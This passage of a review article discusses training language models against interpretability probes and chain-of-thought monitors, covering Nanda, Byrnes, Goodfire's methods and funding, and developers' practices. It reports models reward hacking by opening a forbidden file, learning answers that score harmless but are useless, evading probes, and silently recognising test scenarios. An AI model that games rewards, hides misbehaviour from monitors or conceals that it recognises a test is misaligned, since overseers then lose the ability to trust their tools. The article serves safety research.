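The same commenter worried that developers may adopt a technique that reduces reward hacking unless someone shows that it hides misbehaviour. The commenter thinks developers should have to show that it does not. Nanda answered that outside researchers could easily test for this, and that investigating the danger is a high priority. He would also want evidence that the technique had failed at its purpose or had damaged a tool that people need.

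Nanda later co-authored one such test, a study by Wong and colleagues. It found that a probe fitted on the training task suppressed reward hacking. However, preventing evasion entirely required fitting the probe to runs with the same random seed, which is probably too expensive for most real training. The study shows that independent tests are possible, as Nanda says, but it came after Goodfire had started to develop the methods, which is the order the commenter feared.

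### Byrnes's conditional defence

Steven Byrnes, who studies brain-like AI, agrees that straightforward training on interpretability tools is almost certainly a bad idea for language models. He makes an exception for tools so thorough that no problematic thought could escape detection, but thinks attempts to develop them are unlikely to succeed. He defends research on a different kind of system, inspired by the human brain.

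People can feel distress when they believe a faraway friend is suffering. Byrnes concludes that the brain's innate reward system responds to what a person believes, much as a model's reward might depend on the output of an interpretability tool. He thinks this can work because the brain stores beliefs and desires separately, updating beliefs when predictions turn out to be wrong and desires in response to rewards. In his simplified model, desires are a linear function that assigns a score to each thought or plan.

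Suppose a person receives less reward the more strongly they believe that a friend is suffering. The reward can teach them to prefer plans that help the friend, but it can't directly weaken the belief, because the belief's strength depends on how well it predicts what they see and hear. Language models don't have this separation between beliefs trained by prediction and preferences trained by reward, so a penalty on an internal reading can also change the representation that produces it.

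Byrnes's design removes the activation term of the two-part gradient and keeps the sampling term. He later added a footnote explaining why this is not completely safe. Suppose a system already has two deceptive plans, only one of which triggers the tool. The reward would not directly create the other plan, but would make it more common if the system tried it by chance. The system might also reach such a plan gradually if each step towards it earned a slightly higher reward. In the comments, Byrnes adds that the mechanism is not very robust even in humans, who can learn to turn their attention away from whatever triggers an unpleasant reaction.

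The frozen-copy experiment is the closest test of his idea, because its reward also couldn't change the activations the probe read for a given text. The results fit both his main claim and his footnote. The original probe kept working, but in long runs the model learned to give answers that scored as harmless but weren't useful.

A commenter suggested building the same separation into a language model with *gradient routing*, a technique that restricts which weights a training signal can change. But the commenter also pointed out that a language model may not have separate parameters for beliefs and desires.

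### The dispute over Goodfire

Much of this debate took place in February 2026, after Goodfire's chief scientist and co-founder, Tom McGrath, published *Intentionally designing the future of AI*. He proposes using interpretability to decide what a model learns from each training example. A text that solves mathematics problems in pirate language, for instance, teaches a model both mathematics and pirate language. To separate the two, McGrath computes for each SAE latent

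average over tokens of zⱼ (dⱼ·g)

where zⱼ is the latent's activity, dⱼ is its direction, and g is the gradient in the residual stream. The result estimates how strongly the example would affect what the latent represents. Developers could then keep the mathematics and reject the pirate language.

This depends on the latents' labels remaining correct while the model changes. McGrath acknowledges that keeping tools up to date as meanings drift is perhaps the most difficult challenge. He also warns that simply removing the pirate directions from the gradient fails, because the model learns another way to express the concept. Fel and colleagues' experiments support this warning, since the concept returned after a fixed projection. Goodfire calls its alternative "not fighting backprop", meaning methods that don't oppose what the training data teach.

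Critics fear that Goodfire will help leading AI companies train on models' internals and so ruin the tools that auditors need. One of McGrath's two main answers is that a reward probe run on a frozen copy of the model can still work on the trained model. Prasad and colleagues found that this held for ranking responses, but they used a single seed.

His second answer is to use different tools for training and testing. Training needs tools that use little compute, such as SAEs, whereas a final test can use slower ones, such as activation oracles or automated agents that investigate a model. McGrath notes that different tools can rely on the same assumptions and may therefore miss the same problems. He describes all such solutions as "currently hypothetical" and says they would need extensive testing before anyone used them in a frontier training run. Nanda lists as an open question whether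 training against a probe would also damage activation oracles.

Goodfire published the study by Fel and colleagues in November 2026, and Booth (2026) reported on it for TIME in *Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior*. A model trained on Countdown without a penalty later opened the forbidden file in 99% of chess puzzles, while the penalised models hardly ever opened it. The penalised models solved 48% to 60% of the puzzles honestly when the direction came from the model itself, and 71% when it came from a frozen model. Booth notes that Goodfire has tested the technique only on models about 1/300th the size of frontier systems.

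Thomas Fel told Booth that a changed pattern is not necessarily lost, which is consistent with the refitting results. McGrath said the technique could be one of the biggest advances in alignment if Goodfire can scale it and overcome any loss of monitorability. Dan Balsam, Goodfire's chief technology officer, also believes that developers should avoid certain training techniques altogether, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Thinking in Silico*.

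Goodfire has a financial interest in whether interpretability tools are used in training. It raised $150 million in February 2026 at a valuation of $1.25 billion, and it rents its tools to other AI companies. Its funding announcement lists "intentional design of models" as the first of two main uses for its platform. Booth discloses that Salesforce, whose chief executive Marc Benioff owns TIME, is an investor in Goodfire. Verdict's *Goodfire secures $50m funding to advance AI interpretability research* reports that Anthropic has also invested.

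Nanda doubts that leading developers would become major customers. He says there are only about five, thinks they could develop the methods themselves, and doesn't expect any of them to pay much more than $25 million. A commenter replied that it was hard to see where else the company would earn the profits to justify its valuation. Either way, replications by researchers with no stake in the company would be valuable.

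### What developers say they do

Anthropic audited Claude Opus 4.6 before release using natural language autoencoders, according to The Decoder's *AI safety tests have a new problem*. One part of each autoencoder turns an activation into a written description, and another tries to reconstruct the activation from that description.

In one test scenario, Opus 4.6 learned that an engineer who was having an affair planned to shut it down. It refused to blackmail him and never mentioned that the situation might be a test, but descriptions of its activations referred to the scenario as constructed. In ten of 16 evaluations, the autoencoder indicated that the model recognised a test more than 5% of the time, but the model hardly ever said so in most of them.

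The held-out-tool argument aims to protect this kind of evidence. If Anthropic had trained the model to reduce these readings, a low rate could mean either that the model no longer recognised tests or that the tool no longer detected when it did. The pre-deployment audit is different from following the same features through a series of training snapshots. Nanda regards the use of interpretability in Anthropic's system cards, the safety documents it publishes with new models, as experimental, and thinks Anthropic's safety conclusions don't depend on it.

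Booth reports that Anthropic also uses probes as guardrails, which flag possible problems before an answer reaches the user. A guardrail does not affect the model's weights unless developers use its results in training.

Developers have a clearer norm for the *chain of thought*, the reasoning that a model writes before its answer. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, recommends that, all else equal, developers avoid training this reasoning to "look nice". It also wants them to publish evaluations of how well people can monitor the reasoning.

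Developers can fail to keep a signal out of training even when they have said they intend to. Redwood Research's *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic exposed chains of thought to the oversight used in training for Claude Opus 4, Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. Unclear priorities seem to have caused the first case, and technical errors the other two. OpenAI made a similar mistake. According to Redwood Research's *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, the affected grader was involved in 1.5% of the training episodes for GPT-5.4 Thinking. A probe's score could accidentally affect the reward in the same way.

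Nanda wrote in February 2026 that "no one can be bothered with the internals", which describes a lack of interest in training on activations rather than a commitment to avoid it. It is unclear whether any leading developer has made such a commitment. Nanda thinks the practice is unlikely in the near future because training systems are complicated, but one commenter estimated that adding a probe's score to a reward would take a few days at most.

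It is also not always clear what counts as "training on internals". As noted in the discussion of Nanda's essay, a reward model with a linear output is essentially a probe on a network's last layer, and developers have used such models for years. A reward model is normally separate from the model being trained, so using one is more like scoring with a frozen copy than passing gradients through a probe. A ban would therefore have to specify which model's internals it covers and whether gradients may pass through them.
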